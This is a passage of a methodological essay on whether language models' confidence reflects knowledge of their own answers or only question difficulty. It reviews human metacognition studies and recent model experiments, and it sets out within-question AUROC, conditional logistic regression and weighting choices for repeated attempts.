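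The inflation also affected a measure designed to adjust for how well people do the task. Psychologists write *d′* for a person's ability to distinguish the stimuli, and meta-*d′* for the value of *d′* that would produce the observed confidence ratings if the person judged their own answers perfectly. Dividing meta-*d′* by *d′* should allow a fair comparison between people with different accuracy. But this ratio was 0.178 higher when computed across all the trials than at a single contrast, so adjusting for average accuracy is not enough when difficulty varies. Rahnev and Fleming recommend using a single level of difficulty or, if there are several, computing the score at each level and averaging. Computing AUROC within each question follows the same advice.

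Accuracy can affect the measures even without this kind of mixing. Vuorre and Metcalfe (2021), in *Measures of relative metacognitive accuracy are confounded with task performance*, examine the effect of guessing on multiple-choice tests. Suppose two people always know whether they are guessing, and each answers 100 questions with four options. The first knows 80 answers, guesses the other 20 and gets 5 of them right, for an AUROC of 0.97. The second knows 20 answers, guesses the other 80 and gets 20 of them right, for an AUROC of 0.75. The second person scores lower, even though both are equally aware of when they are guessing, because more of their correct answers are lucky guesses, which they can't tell apart from unlucky ones. For the same reason, a weak language model could look less self-aware than a strong one on a multiple-choice benchmark.

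Rahnev (2025) has since assessed 17 measures of metacognition. He found that all of them were valid, meaning that they measure something about how well people evaluate their decisions, but many depended strongly on task performance. Most also had poor test-retest reliability, so a person's score on one occasion was a poor predictor of their score on another. He concludes that no measure is perfect and that the best choice depends on the experiment. This is a reason to doubt that a better statistic from psychology will remove the effect of question difficulty.

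### When everyone answers the same questions

Difficulty can also mislead through the choice of questions. Psychologists usually compute a gamma for each participant and then test whether the average differs from zero. Murayama, Sakaki and colleagues (2014) showed in *Type-1 error inflation in the traditional by-participant analysis to metamemory accuracy* that this can produce far too many false positives when participants all see the same items.

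In a hypothetical experiment, people study ten words and predict which ones they will remember. Across the language as a whole, their predictions are no better than chance, but among these ten words, the ones they think are memorable may happen to be easy to recall. If "lobster" is one of those words, most participants will give it a high rating and most will remember it. Nearly everyone then tends to have a positive gamma. The statistical test treats these gammas as independent evidence, although they all result from the same chance selection of words. Another ten words could have produced negative gammas.

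Adding participants makes this problem worse, because a more precise estimate of the accidental correlation is more likely to be statistically significant. The problem shrinks with more words, since accidents tend to cancel out. Murayama and colleagues simulated experiments with 20 to 80 participants and 10 to 70 words, in which predictions had no overall relationship to memory. The test should have found a relationship 5% of the time. In the worst cases, with few words and many participants, it found one more than 30% of the time. When they made all the words equally easy to remember, the rate went back to about 5%.

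They propose a mixed-effects model, which estimates differences between people and between items at the same time. If *π<sub>ij</sub>* is the probability that person *j* remembers item *i*, and *x<sub>ij</sub>* is the person's confidence that they will, the model is

$$\log\frac{\pi_{ij}}{1-\pi_{ij}} = \beta_0 + u_i + v_j + (\beta_1 + s_j)\,x_{ij}$$

Here *u<sub>i</sub>* is how easy the item is, *v<sub>j</sub>* is how good the person's memory is, *β*<sub>1</sub> is the average relationship between confidence and memory, and *s<sub>j</sub>* is how much the person's own relationship differs from that average. The model accounts for the items being a sample, so it doesn't count a chance pattern in those items as separate evidence from each participant. In the simulations its false-positive rate stayed close to 5%, and it detected real relationships about as well as the usual analysis.

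The same caution applies to a researcher who tests 80 language models on the same ten questions, or samples each question a thousand times, because neither makes up for having only ten questions. It may also apply to probes. *Stimulus-specific random effects inflate false-positive classification accuracy in multivariate-voxel-pattern-analysis* (Kajimura, Hoshino and Murayama) describes the same kind of inflation in classifiers applied to patterns of brain activity.

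A mixed-effects model helps establish whether a relationship would hold for new questions, but that relationship could still be that confidence is higher on easy ones. The model assumes that *u<sub>i</sub>* is unrelated to confidence. When confidence follows difficulty, *β*<sub>1</sub> combines differences between questions with differences within them. Separating the two takes a further step, such as subtracting the average confidence for each question.

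### Confidence follows the popular answer

So far, difficulty has made confidence look better than it is. But Asher Koriat, a psychologist at the University of Haifa, found questions on which people are more confident when they are wrong. *Subjective Confidence in One's Answers* (Koriat, 2008) describes the puzzle that led to this work. In the 1970s he asked people to match pairs of opposites in foreign languages, such as *chou* and *mei*, with English pairs such as "beautiful" and "ugly". They were right 58% of the time, a little better than chance. More surprisingly, accuracy rose from 54% on the answers they called wild guesses to 66% on those they were most sure of. Some of the words came from languages they had never heard of, so it was unclear how they could tell which guesses were right.

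Koriat argued that people's confidence does not come from knowing whether they are right. When most people answer a question correctly, the right answer is also the popular one, so confidence might follow whatever makes an answer popular. To test whether confidence follows correctness or popularity, he needed questions that most people get wrong.

In the 2008 experiment, 41 students answered 105 two-option general-knowledge questions and rated their confidence from 50% to 100%. Koriat had deliberately included misleading questions. The average gamma correlation between confidence and correctness was 0.24 across all questions. It was 0.47 on the 35 questions where a clear majority chose the right answer, and close to zero on the 57 without a clear majority. On the 13 where a clear majority chose the wrong answer, it was −0.24, so students were more confident when they were wrong. Koriat's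 consensuality principle is that confidence follows the answer most people choose, so it predicts correctness well only where most people are right.

Koriat points out that the overall gamma of 0.24 therefore depended on how many misleading questions he included. But popularity may not fully explain the students' confidence. He also compared 13 questions that most students got right with 13 that most got wrong, matched for the size of the majority. Students were more confident in the majority answer than in the minority answer by 15.8 percentage points when the majority was right, but by only 4.8 points when it was wrong. If only popularity mattered, the two gaps should have been about the same. If the effects of popularity and correctness add up, popularity accounts for about 10 points and correctness for about 5. This is a rough estimate from 26 questions, but it suggests that the students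 had some information about which answers were true.

To explain why people are more confident in popular answers, Koriat (2012), in *The Self-Consistency Model of Subjective Confidence*, proposes that people consider a question several times in slightly different ways before they answer. Each consideration favours one option. People choose the option favoured by the majority, and the larger the majority, the more confident they are. If a person samples seven considerations from a pool in which 75% favour one answer, they will choose that answer 93% of the time. At least six of the seven considerations will favour it in 44.5% of cases, but at least six will favour the other answer in only about 0.1%. People who choose the less popular answer therefore usually do so by a narrow margin, and feel less sure. If everyone draws on much the same pool, confidence will rise with popularity even though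 nobody knows what the others chose.

Two findings from the 2008 experiment fit this account. Students chose popular answers faster, whether or not they were right. When they retook the test after a short break, they repeated 83% of their answers, and their original confidence had averaged 72.5% on those and 56.4% on the ones they changed. Koriat and Adiv (2015) review similar results from other tasks, and Koriat (2024) concludes that confidence tracks how reliably a person would make the same choice, and tracks accuracy only indirectly.

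### How far the comparison with models goes

The statistical arguments apply unchanged to models, but the numbers from human studies, such as the students' gamma of 0.28 for feeling of knowing, are not evidence of what a model would score.

A bigger difference is that people can't answer the same question many times as if it were new, because they remember what they said. Koriat (2011), in *Subjective Confidence in Perceptual Judgments*, came about as close to this as a human experiment can. He had 39 students judge which of two line drawings was longer, for 40 pairs of drawings, and repeated the whole set five times. When students gave different answers to the same pair, their confidence averaged 62.7 out of 100 for the answer they chose more often and 59.0 for the other. Memory of earlier answers could have caused this difference, but even in the first round, confidence was higher for answers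 that students went on to repeat more often.

A researcher can start each of a language model's attempts at a question from the same prompt, with no memory of the other attempts. This removes carry-over between attempts, along with the changes in alertness and practice that, according to Rahnev and Fleming, make it impossible to hold difficulty perfectly constant for people. Repeated attempts also give a direct estimate of how hard the question is for that model. Nelson and colleagues had to estimate difficulty from other people's answers. A study with one attempt per question can similarly use answers from other models, which share some of the same difficulties, but repeated attempts make this unnecessary.

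There are good reasons to doubt that models judge their answers the way people do. Koriat's theory relies on cues such as hesitation and decision time, which have no obvious equivalent when a model answers with a single letter. The human tasks, such as picking one of two lines, also left no working to check, whereas a model that has written two pages of algebra may have made a visible mistake. The human results could therefore underestimate how well a model can tell its good attempts from its bad ones.

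Still, the consensuality principle suggests checking whether a single model is more confident in the answer it gives most often. Agreement among the model's samples also measures this frequency. If so, confidence would be higher for right attempts on questions the model usually gets right, and higher for wrong attempts on questions where it keeps giving the same wrong answer. Koriat predicted this pattern for individual people, too.

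Even a within-question AUROC could then mislead. A model might answer 100 two-option questions repeatedly, giving both answers at least once to each question, and always be more confident in the answer it gives more often. If that answer is right on 70 of the questions, the AUROC is 1 on those 70 and 0 on the other 30. The average is 0.70, although the model's confidence reflects only which answer it gives more often. Reporting the AUROC separately for questions with pass rates above and below one half would reveal the reversal.

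## Studies with one attempt per question

With one attempt per question, researchers can't compare right and wrong attempts at the same question. They can only estimate how well the question alone predicts success and check whether confidence improves the prediction. One method adds the confidence signal to a baseline that uses only the question. The other includes both difficulty and confidence in a regression.

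### Adding confidence to a question-only baseline

The first method has five steps:

1. Split the questions into a training set and a test set. If two models attempted the same question, keep both attempts in the same set, so that the baseline can't succeed by memorising questions.
2. Fit a baseline that predicts correctness from features of the question, such as its topic and length.
3. Fit a second predictor with the same features plus the confidence signal.
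4. Compute the AUROC of each on the test questions and take the difference.
5. Resample the test questions many times to find a 95% interval for the difference.

The test set is necessary because extra features almost always improve the fit to the training data, even if they are random numbers. The comparison with the baseline is also needed, since a signal can have a high AUROC and still add nothing to the baseline. If the baseline and a confidence signal each have an AUROC of 0.80, and the two together also have an AUROC of 0.80, the signal contains no useful information beyond the question's features.

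*It's the Problem, Not the Path*, a single-author preprint, used this method to test whether the first 512 tokens of a solution reveal how it will end. The author preregistered the test, fixing the features, the type of predictor and the criterion for success before looking at the test results. Two small open models each wrote one long solution to each of 89 competition mathematics problems, 17 of which were for testing. The baseline predictor used the benchmark's human difficulty level, the topic, which model wrote the solution and five counts from the problem's text (characters, words, numbers, operators and equations). The second predictor added fifteen summaries of the model's internal signals, such as the average entropy of its next-token probabilities and how much its hidden states changed between tokens.

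Adding the early signals raised the baseline's AUROC from 0.83 to 0.85, with a 95% interval for the gain of −0.054 to +0.167. Success required an interval that excluded zero, so the test failed. In a second test, the target was whether the model could usually solve the problem from scratch within 4,096 tokens. Adding the early signals there lowered the AUROC from 0.88 to 0.78, and the interval for the change again included zero.

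These results don't prove that early signals contain nothing beyond difficulty. The main test had only 33 solutions, and a gain at the top of its interval would raise the AUROC from 0.83 to more than 0.99. To show that an effect is absent, a researcher has to choose in advance a gain too small to matter, say 0.02, and show that the whole interval lies below it. The preprint acknowledges that it set no such margin.

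Other results from the same test also show that 33 solutions are too few to establish much. When the author removed the human difficulty level from the baseline, its AUROC rose from 0.83 to 0.91. Losing relevant information shouldn't help, so a change of this size is probably noise. The baseline also ranked one model's 16 solutions perfectly, so the early signals couldn't improve on it. On the other model's 17 solutions, they raised the AUROC from 0.69 to 0.76.

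The baseline was fairly weak because it used only simple features of the text. A weak baseline is easier to improve on, so its weakness doesn't explain the failure to find a gain. It would have mattered more if the test had found one, because the gain could have come from information about difficulty that the early signals carried and the baseline missed.

### How well difficulty alone can predict success

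The leave-one-out pass rate is a much stronger predictor, with AUROCs of 0.873 on DeepSeek-R1's mathematics solutions and 0.917 on the graduate-level science questions. The science figure is high even though the model could guess correctly from the four answer options. The predictor reached 0.981 in another of the preprint's tests, on 128 mathematics problems with 256 attempts at each.

Published probes that predict whether a reasoning model will succeed have AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.95, but the preprint *It's the Problem, Not the Path* found that few of the studies behind them controlled for difficulty. One probe, which read the first four tokens of each solution, scored 0.84 with one solution per problem. The preprint found that a close reconstruction of this probe did no better than chance when comparing attempts at the same problem.

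The pass-rate figures come from other datasets and models, so they don't show that the published probes detect only difficulty. But they mean that an AUROC of 0.9 isn't evidence that a probe detects anything besides difficulty.

### Difficulty as a covariate

The second method fits a regression to all the attempts at once. If *C* is the model's confidence and *D* is a measure of the question's difficulty, a logistic regression has the form

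$$\log\frac{P(\text{correct})}{1 - P(\text{correct})} = \beta_0 + \beta_C\,C + \beta_D\,D$$

*β<sub>C</sub>* measures the relationship between confidence and correctness among questions with the same measured difficulty. If it is clearly above zero, confidence contains information that the difficulty measure doesn't. The formula assumes that each step in difficulty has the same effect on the log-odds. If the real relationship is curved, confidence may partly make up for the poor fit and look more informative than it is.

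Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, used a similar regression, but to predict whether a model would abstain. They gave GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four options each, and used the probability of its chosen option, rescaled to improve calibration, as its confidence. They then asked the same questions again with a fifth option, to abstain. The predictors were the model's confidence in the first round and the question's difficulty, which they measured as GPT-4o's pass rate over 20 runs of the question with the options in different orders.

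Confidence predicted abstention much better than difficulty did. A 0.1 increase in confidence reduced the probability of abstaining by about 12 percentage points, and once confidence was in the regression, the effect of difficulty was only marginal (*p* = 0.053). To test whether confidence affects abstention causally, the researchers also shifted the hidden states of Gemma 3 27B, an open model, toward those it had on high-confidence or low-confidence questions. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions under the strongest shift toward low confidence and on 7.0% under the strongest shift toward high confidence.

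This is good evidence that models use confidence to decide whether to answer, and that question difficulty doesn't account for the effect. But the regression predicts abstention, not correctness. Suppose a model is confident about famous people and unsure about obscure ones, whether or not its answers are right, and abstains whenever it is unsure. Its confidence would predict abstention very well but wouldn't help distinguish right answers about obscure people from wrong ones.

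How well stated confidence predicts abstention can differ from how well it predicts correctness. Stated confidence was worse than token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones, but it still improved predictions of abstention in all four models Kumaran and colleagues tested, after they had accounted for token probabilities and difficulty. Testing whether confidence tracks accuracy among equally difficult questions would require the same regression with correctness as the outcome.

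### What an imperfect measure leaves behind

Both methods control only for difficulty as the researcher measured it. If that measure is noisy, confidence can improve the prediction because it is a better measure of difficulty, even if it contains no information about the attempt.

Suppose a model has a pass rate of 0.9 on 500 easy questions and 0.1 on 500 hard ones. Its confidence is high on every easy question and low on every hard one, so it depends only on the question. A researcher scores one attempt per question and measures difficulty by whether one other attempt was right. That other attempt succeeds on 450 of the easy questions and 50 of the hard ones. Among these 500 questions, which all have the same measured difficulty, the results are:

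| Confidence | Questions | Scored attempts that are right |
|---|---|---|
| High | 450 | 405 (90%) |
| Low | 50 | 5 (10%) |

Confidence still looks informative after the control. The difficulty measure alone has an AUROC of 0.82, and adding confidence raises it to 0.90. The whole gain comes from the 50 easy and 50 hard questions that the other attempt put in the wrong group.

In a linear regression, the size of the problem has a simple formula. Let *Y* be 1 for a right attempt and 0 for a wrong one, and let *r* be the share of the variance in measured difficulty that reflects true difficulty, with random error making up the rest. If difficulty is the only link between confidence and correctness, the covariance that remains after adjustment is

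$$\operatorname{cov}(C, Y \mid D) = (1 - r)\,\operatorname{cov}(C, Y)$$

In the example, the pass rates have a variance of 0.16 and a single outcome has a variance of 0.25, so *r* is 0.64 and 36% of the covariance remains. With ten other attempts, *r* is 0.16/(0.16 + 0.09/10), or 0.95, and about 5% remains. Adding questions makes the remaining relationship easier to detect without reducing this share, so when the difficulty measure is poor, a large study is more likely than a small one to report a significant effect of confidence.

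When the measure of difficulty used as a baseline is crude, a negative result is easier to interpret than a positive one. If confidence adds nothing to a crude baseline in a large study, it probably adds little to a good one. If it does add something, the researcher still has to show that the baseline didn't miss part of the difficulty.

### Whose difficulty?

A difficulty measure can also be precise and still measure the wrong thing. A question might be hard for students but easy for language models, for example. The choice of measure therefore determines what a gain from adding confidence could mean, even if there is no noise at all:

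| Difficulty measure in the control | What a gain could reflect |
|---|---|
| Human difficulty or features of the text | Difficulty for models in general, this model's own limits, or the attempt |
| Results of other models | This model's own limits or the attempt |
| This model's own true pass rate | The attempt |

Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained probes on the hidden states of small open models at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. One set predicted how hard students had found a competition mathematics problem, and another predicted the model's own pass rate on the same problem, which the researchers estimated from 5 or 50 attempts. Predicted and measured values had rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87 for human difficulty and 0.40 to 0.64 for the model's pass rate.

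The hidden states therefore contained more accessible information about what students find hard than about what the model would get wrong. For GPT-OSS-20B, the correlation for the model's own pass rate fell from 0.58 to 0.40 as the researchers increased how much it reasoned, although its accuracy on mathematics rose. This makes some sense, since a reading taken before a long solution begins can't reflect what happens during it.

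The researchers also tested two baselines that used only the question, one based on its length and the other on which words it contained. The probes usually did better. For example, a probe that predicted whether Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B would solve mathematics problems had an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.64 for the word-based predictor. But for Qwen2.5-1.5B, a general-purpose model, question length scored 0.73 and the probe only 0.68. For one of the models they tested on coding problems, the word-based predictor scored 0.83 and the probe 0.81. These tests also differ from the five-step method, because they compare the probe with each baseline instead of adding it to one.

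Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that models encode a model-specific notion of difficulty, because the probe for a model's success predicted the model's failures better than human difficulty did, and the probe's predictions agreed less with human difficulty as the model did more reasoning. These results show that the probes detect something other than difficulty for students, but it may not be specific to one model, since the same problems might be hard for most language models. Testing this would require comparing the results with other models' results on the same problems.

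They used a separate probe for each of five models or settings to choose which should answer each problem. On one benchmark, this matched the accuracy of the best model or setting while cutting costs by about 70%. The savings are useful, but a signal that tracked only the difficulty shared across models could produce savings too, so this result also leaves open whether the probes track anything more.

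Difficulty for people differs a great deal from difficulty for models. Bao and colleagues measured difficulty as the failure rate of eight language models, and its rank correlation with human-derived difficulty was 0.54 on one set of mathematics problems and 0.35 on another. A study that controls for human difficulty could therefore leave much of the difficulty for models uncontrolled. The failure rate is itself a coarse measure, since eight models give only nine possible values, or eight when the researchers leave out the model they are studying.

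Bao and colleagues also found that the length of a model's solution predicted the failure rate of the other models about as well as semantic entropy did, with correlations of 0.49 and 0.57 on the two datasets. Since anyone who can see a solution can measure its length, some of what looks like access to a model's uncertainty may be available to an ordinary reader.

### A shared scale of difficulty

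If confidence reflects a model's knowledge of its own limits, two models that differ in confidence should also tend to differ in performance. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, tested this with 20 models from seven developers on six benchmarks. They measured confidence mainly by asking a model whether it could solve a question, yes or no, usually before it had tried.

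The researchers first measured how closely the models agreed. Two models might rank the questions in the same order but use different cutoffs, so that one says yes to 80% of them and the other to 40%. The researchers therefore used the tetrachoric correlation, which estimates how closely two such underlying rankings agree from the yes-or-no answers alone. On a set of general-knowledge questions, a single shared factor accounted for about 55% of the variation in the models' underlying confidence. Two other benchmarks, of legal and multi-subject questions, also showed a shared factor, but it was less dominant. On mathematics and scientific coding, the pattern was less clear, and the data didn't fit the statistic's assumptions.

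Moran and Whiting then compared pairs of models to see whether the more confident one did better on each question. On the general-knowledge questions, the average rank correlation between differences in confidence and differences in performance was only 0.037. Even this may overstate the relationship, because a strong model that always says yes and a weak model that always says no would produce a positive correlation without either assessing the question. When they compared only models with similar accuracy, the relationship disappeared on every benchmark except one made up of mathematics problems.

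The exception arose because some reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems step by step, had solved the problem when asked only whether they could. Confidence was informative mainly in pairs of one reasoning model and one other model. Moran and Whiting don't count solving the problem first as self-knowledge, because they define self-knowledge as the ability to assess a capability without using it. That definition is reasonable but narrower than what most users care about. A person who tries a problem before saying whether they can solve it has learned something about their own limits.

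The researchers also compared a model's confidence with the average confidence of all the models. For each benchmark they chose a model of typical accuracy and asked it 20 times whether it could answer each question. The share of times it said yes was its confidence. The table shows the AUROC for predicting the chosen model's correctness, along with a simple classifier that used only features of the question's text:

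| Questions | Model | Its own confidence | Average confidence of all models | Question text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | GPT-4o | 0.731 | 0.751 | 0.502 |
| General knowledge | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.622 | 0.750 | 0.536 |
| Multiple subjects | GPT-4o | 0.632 | 0.630 | 0.635 |
| Law | Gemini Flash | 0.474 | 0.532 | 0.662 |
| Mathematics | GPT-4o | 0.630 | 0.742 | 0.634 |
| Olympiad mathematics | Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.664 | 0.728 | 0.564 |
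| Scientific coding | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.590 | 0.657 | 0.543 |

The group's average confidence was a better predictor than the model's own confidence in six of the seven comparisons, and practically tied in the other. The question's text alone matched or beat the model's own confidence on three benchmarks. The group result is the reverse of what Nelson and colleagues found for feelings of knowing, where students' own feelings predicted their results better than other people's average feelings did. Averaging gives the group an advantage by canceling out individual errors, but the average in the student study had the same advantage.

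A model's confidence could still add information to the group's, even though it predicts less well alone. The table doesn't test this. The comparison of pairs is better evidence, but it used one yes-or-no answer per question, so it can't detect small differences in confidence. Kadavath and colleagues found a model-specific effect of about six percentage points in P(IK), which could easily leave a yes-or-no answer unchanged.

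Kadavath and colleagues had also trained their models to predict their own success, while Moran and Whiting asked theirs without such training. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) reports that stated confidence was almost unrelated to accuracy before training, and that training strengthened the relationship substantially in all ten models tested. The improvement could still come from learning which questions are hard in general. Probes may also rely on general difficulty, since *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) cites evidence that much of the information in hidden states about a model's correctness is shared with other models.

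### Which question is harder?

Most of these judgements come before the model has an answer. Shrivastava, Kumar and Liang (2025), in *Language Models Prefer What They Know*, tested how much seeing its own answers helps a model make such judgements. They showed a model two questions with its answers and asked which one it was more confident of having answered correctly. The model compared each question with several others, and the researchers turned the results into a confidence score for each question, much as chess ratings turn game results into a score for each player.

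They judged the confidence scores by selective accuracy, which is the model's accuracy on the questions it is most confident about, averaged over every cutoff from the top few questions to the whole set. A random ranking would give the model's overall accuracy, so the numbers are high to begin with and aren't comparable with AUROC. Over 14 multiple-choice datasets, GPT-4o scored 87.2% with this method and 84.0% when it stated its confidence in each answer.

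As a control, the researchers removed GPT-4o's answers and asked which of the two questions was harder for it to answer correctly. The score fell to 81.9%, only about two points below that of ordinary stated confidence, even though stated confidence came with a particular answer. This suggests that much of the value of stated confidence on these datasets could come from recognising hard questions.

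The drop of 5.3 points from 87.2% suggests that seeing the answers helps. The answers might provide information about whether a particular answer is right, which would support claim 3. But the control also changed the wording of the question, which could itself have lowered the score. An answer could also make a question's difficulty easier to judge, for example by showing what kind of calculation it requires. Shrivastava and colleagues could have learned more by showing GPT-4o's answers to a different model. If that model's comparisons had been just as accurate, the useful information would have been in the text, where any capable reader could find it.

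### Is difficulty a confound?

A confound is a third factor that makes a relationship look like evidence for a claim it doesn't support, so whether difficulty is a confound depends on what the researcher is trying to show. Difficulty is not a confound for claim 1, that confidence predicts accuracy across a set of questions, because recognising hard questions is a legitimate way to make that prediction.

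There is a good argument that question difficulty isn't a confound for claim 2 either. A student who skips the integrals in an exam because she always gets them wrong knows something about her own limits, even though integrals are difficult.

But the student might also skip the integrals because everyone says they are hard. If her classmates, or a stranger who had read the exam paper, could predict her mark on each question as well as she could, her predictions would be no evidence that she knew anything about herself. Similarly, recognising a hard question supports claim 2 only if the model predicts its own success better than other models or readers can. Gemini Flash clearly failed this test on the legal questions, where its own confidence had an AUROC of 0.474 and a simple classifier that saw only the text reached 0.662.

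The problem with this standard is that two models can have the same accurate self-knowledge. If they fail on exactly the same questions and both know it, their confidence will be identical, and each model's confidence will predict the other's results as well as its own. This concern has empirical support. Moran and Whiting found that a single factor accounted for about 68% of the variation in the models' underlying performance on the general-knowledge questions. We would expect models with similar abilities and good self-knowledge to agree about which questions are hard, so the shared scale of confidence is weak evidence against claim 2.

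The informative questions are those on which models perform differently. Kadavath and colleagues compared two models on such questions and found a small advantage for self-knowledge. Moran and Whiting also relied on them when comparing equally accurate models, and found no such advantage outside mathematics. The evidence for claim 2 is therefore thin, and all of it comes from models trained to predict their own success.

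However difficulty is measured, it is a confound for claim 3. To rule it out, a researcher would have to control for the model's own pass rate on each question, and a single attempt doesn't show whether that rate is 10% or 90%.

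## How to compare right and wrong attempts at the same question

When a model attempts the same question many times, researchers can estimate its pass rate and compare its right attempts with wrong ones at exactly the same difficulty. The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose a model, a prompt and a sampling temperature (a setting that controls how random the choice of each token is), and keep all three fixed.
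2. Draw *k* attempts at each question, starting afresh each time, and record the confidence signal for each attempt.
3. Grade the attempts.
4. Keep the mixed questions, which have at least one right and one wrong attempt.
5. At each mixed question, compute the share of right-wrong pairs in which the right attempt has the higher confidence, counting ties as half.
6. Average these shares over the questions.

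The first step matters because changing the prompt can affect both accuracy and confidence. If half the attempts used a prompt that raised both, right attempts would have higher confidence on average even if confidence depended only on the prompt.

The fourth step can discard a lot of data. If the model's pass rate on a question is *q* and the attempts are independent, all *k* are right with probability *q<sup>k</sup>* and all are wrong with probability (1 − *q*)*<sup>k</sup>*, so

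$$P(\text{mixed}) = 1 - q^k - (1-q)^k$$

A question is mixed for a model if the model gets it right on some attempts and wrong on others. If the model's pass rate on a question is 0.9, the chance of this is about 34% with four attempts and 65% with ten. If the pass rate is 0.99, the chance is only about 10% with ten attempts. Whether a question is mixed therefore depends on the number of attempts as well as on the question. Zhou and colleagues had five models attempt each of 258 questions 512 times, and only 865 of the 1,290 model-question pairs were mixed.

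### Weighting the questions

Suppose a model gets five of ten attempts right at question A, where its confidence is no better than chance, for an AUROC of 0.5. At question B it gets nine of ten right, and the wrong attempt has the lowest confidence, for an AUROC of 1. The average depends on how much each question counts:

| Weight given to each question | Question A | Question B | Average AUROC |
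|---|---|---|---|
| Number of wrong attempts | 5 | 1 | 0.58 |
| Number of right-wrong pairs | 25 | 9 | 0.63 |
| Equal | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Number of right attempts | 5 | 9 | 0.82 |

All four are legitimate averages. Equal weights describe how well the signal works on a typical mixed question, which suits someone who wants to choose the best attempt at each question. Weighting by pairs describes a typical right-wrong pair, and it is the version that appears in the formula for splitting pooled AUROC. If question *q* has *R<sub>q</sub>* right attempts and *W<sub>q</sub>* wrong ones, the pair-weighted average is

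$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} = \frac{\sum_q R_q W_q\,\text{AUROC}_q}{\sum_q R_q W_q}$$

The choice of weights can change a conclusion. One signal Zhou and colleagues tested is the logit gap, the difference in log probability between the model's most probable next token and its twentieth most probable, averaged over the response. Its within-question AUROC was 0.615 with equal weights and 0.583 with pair weights. For one model, Gemma 4-26B, the AUROCs were 0.568 and 0.498, so the signal looked weakly informative with equal weights and no better than chance with pair weights.

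Drawing more attempts can widen the difference between the averages. With ten attempts, a question with five right and five wrong has 25 pairs and a question with one wrong has 9, so the first counts just under three times as much. With 512 attempts, an even split gives 65,536 pairs and a single wrong attempt gives 511, so the first counts about 128 times as much. Weighting by pairs also gives more weight to questions with more attempts, since doubling the attempts quadruples the pairs if the share of right attempts stays the same.

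Equal weights have the opposite weakness. A question with one right and one wrong attempt can only have an AUROC of 0, 0.5 or 1, yet it counts as much in the average as a question with thousands of pairs. A sensible approach is to choose the main weighting before seeing the results and report another alongside it. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* did this for a probe. Weighting questions by their number of wrong attempts, as preregistered, gave an AUROC of 0.496, and pair weights gave 0.515. Neither was distinguishable from chance.

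### Ties

Ties are common when a model states its confidence in round numbers. Suppose a question has 25 right-wrong pairs, of which 20 are tied, four are in the right order and one is in the wrong order. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of (4 + 10)/25, or 0.56. Dropping the ties gives 4/5, or 0.80.

The 0.80 accurately describes the pairs in which confidence differs, but there are only five of them. Someone who used this signal to choose between a right and a wrong attempt would have to guess four times out of five, and would choose correctly 56% of the time overall. Reporting the share of ties along with the AUROC lets readers distinguish a signal that rarely varies from one that varies a lot but is often wrong.

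### Regression without a measure of difficulty

Conditional logistic regression makes the same comparison with a statistical model. It starts from

$$\log\frac{P(\text{correct})}{1-P(\text{correct})} = \alpha_q + \beta\,C$$

where *C* is confidence and *α<sub>q</sub>* covers everything that is the same for all attempts at question *q*, including its difficulty. Take two attempts with confidence *C*<sub>1</sub> and *C*<sub>2</sub>, exactly one of which is right. The probability that it is the first is

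$$\frac{e^{\alpha_q+\beta C_1}}{e^{\alpha_q+\beta C_1}+e^{\alpha_q+\beta C_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(C_1-C_2)}}$$

The *α<sub>q</sub>* terms cancel, so the method doesn't need to measure difficulty. If *β* is 5 and the first attempt's confidence is 0.2 higher than the second's, the first attempt is the right one with probability 0.73. With more than two attempts, the method compares the set of attempts that were actually right with every other set of the same size. Questions whose attempts are all right or all wrong contribute nothing, because only one set of that size is possible.

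This avoids the problem that noisy difficulty measures remove only part of the effect of difficulty. It also doesn't assume, as the mixed-effects model of Murayama and colleagues does, that the ease of an item is unrelated to confidence. An ordinary logistic regression with a separate intercept for each question overstates *β* when there are few attempts per question. With two attempts per question, its estimate is exactly twice the conditional estimate.

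The regression's main advantage over AUROC is that it can include other features of an attempt, such as its length, and estimate what confidence adds to them. However, it assumes that a given difference in confidence means the same thing for every question. AUROC doesn't need this assumption because it uses only the order of the scores within each question.

### Centring the scores

Another way to remove differences between questions is to subtract each question's average confidence from the confidence of every attempt at it. This preserves the order of attempts within a question, so the within-question AUROC stays the same. However, difficulty can still affect the result if the centred scores are pooled to compute one AUROC over all the attempts.

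Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 attempts right on an easy question and 10 of 100 right on a hard one. On the easy question, its confidence is usually 0.9 but falls to 0.4 on a tenth of the right attempts and a tenth of the wrong ones. On the hard question, its confidence is usually 0.1 but rises to 0.6 on a tenth of each. Confidence is unrelated to correctness within either question, so the within-question AUROC is 0.5.

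The average confidence is 0.85 at the easy question and 0.15 at the hard one. After centring, most attempts at the easy question score 0.05 and most at the hard question score −0.05. Since most of the right attempts are at the easy question, the pooled AUROC of the centred scores is 0.75. Centring makes the averages equal but doesn't equalise the shapes of the distributions, which here differ with difficulty. Comparing centred scores only within questions, as with any other scores, avoids this problem.

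Centring is more useful for training a probe. In pooled data, difficulty is often the easiest way to predict which attempts are right, so a probe may learn difficulty and ignore weaker information about the attempt itself. If such a probe has a within-question AUROC of 0.5, the hidden states may still contain that information. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* therefore also trained a probe on hidden states after subtracting each problem's average. The subtraction doesn't require knowing which attempts are right, but it does require several attempts at every question, including any new question the probe has to score.

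### Training, intervals and tests

Splitting the training and test data by question is as important for a probe as it is for a question-only baseline. If the answer to a problem is 42 and the training data contain thirty attempts at it, the probe can learn that attempts containing 42 are right. It would then rank new attempts at the same problem almost perfectly but fail on other problems. Tuning should also use only the training questions, again split by question.

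Confidence intervals should again come from resampling questions, now keeping all the attempts at each question together. The researcher draws questions at random with replacement, recomputes the AUROC, repeats this at least a thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. If several models attempted the same questions, each draw should use the same questions for all of them, as in the study by Zhou and colleagues.

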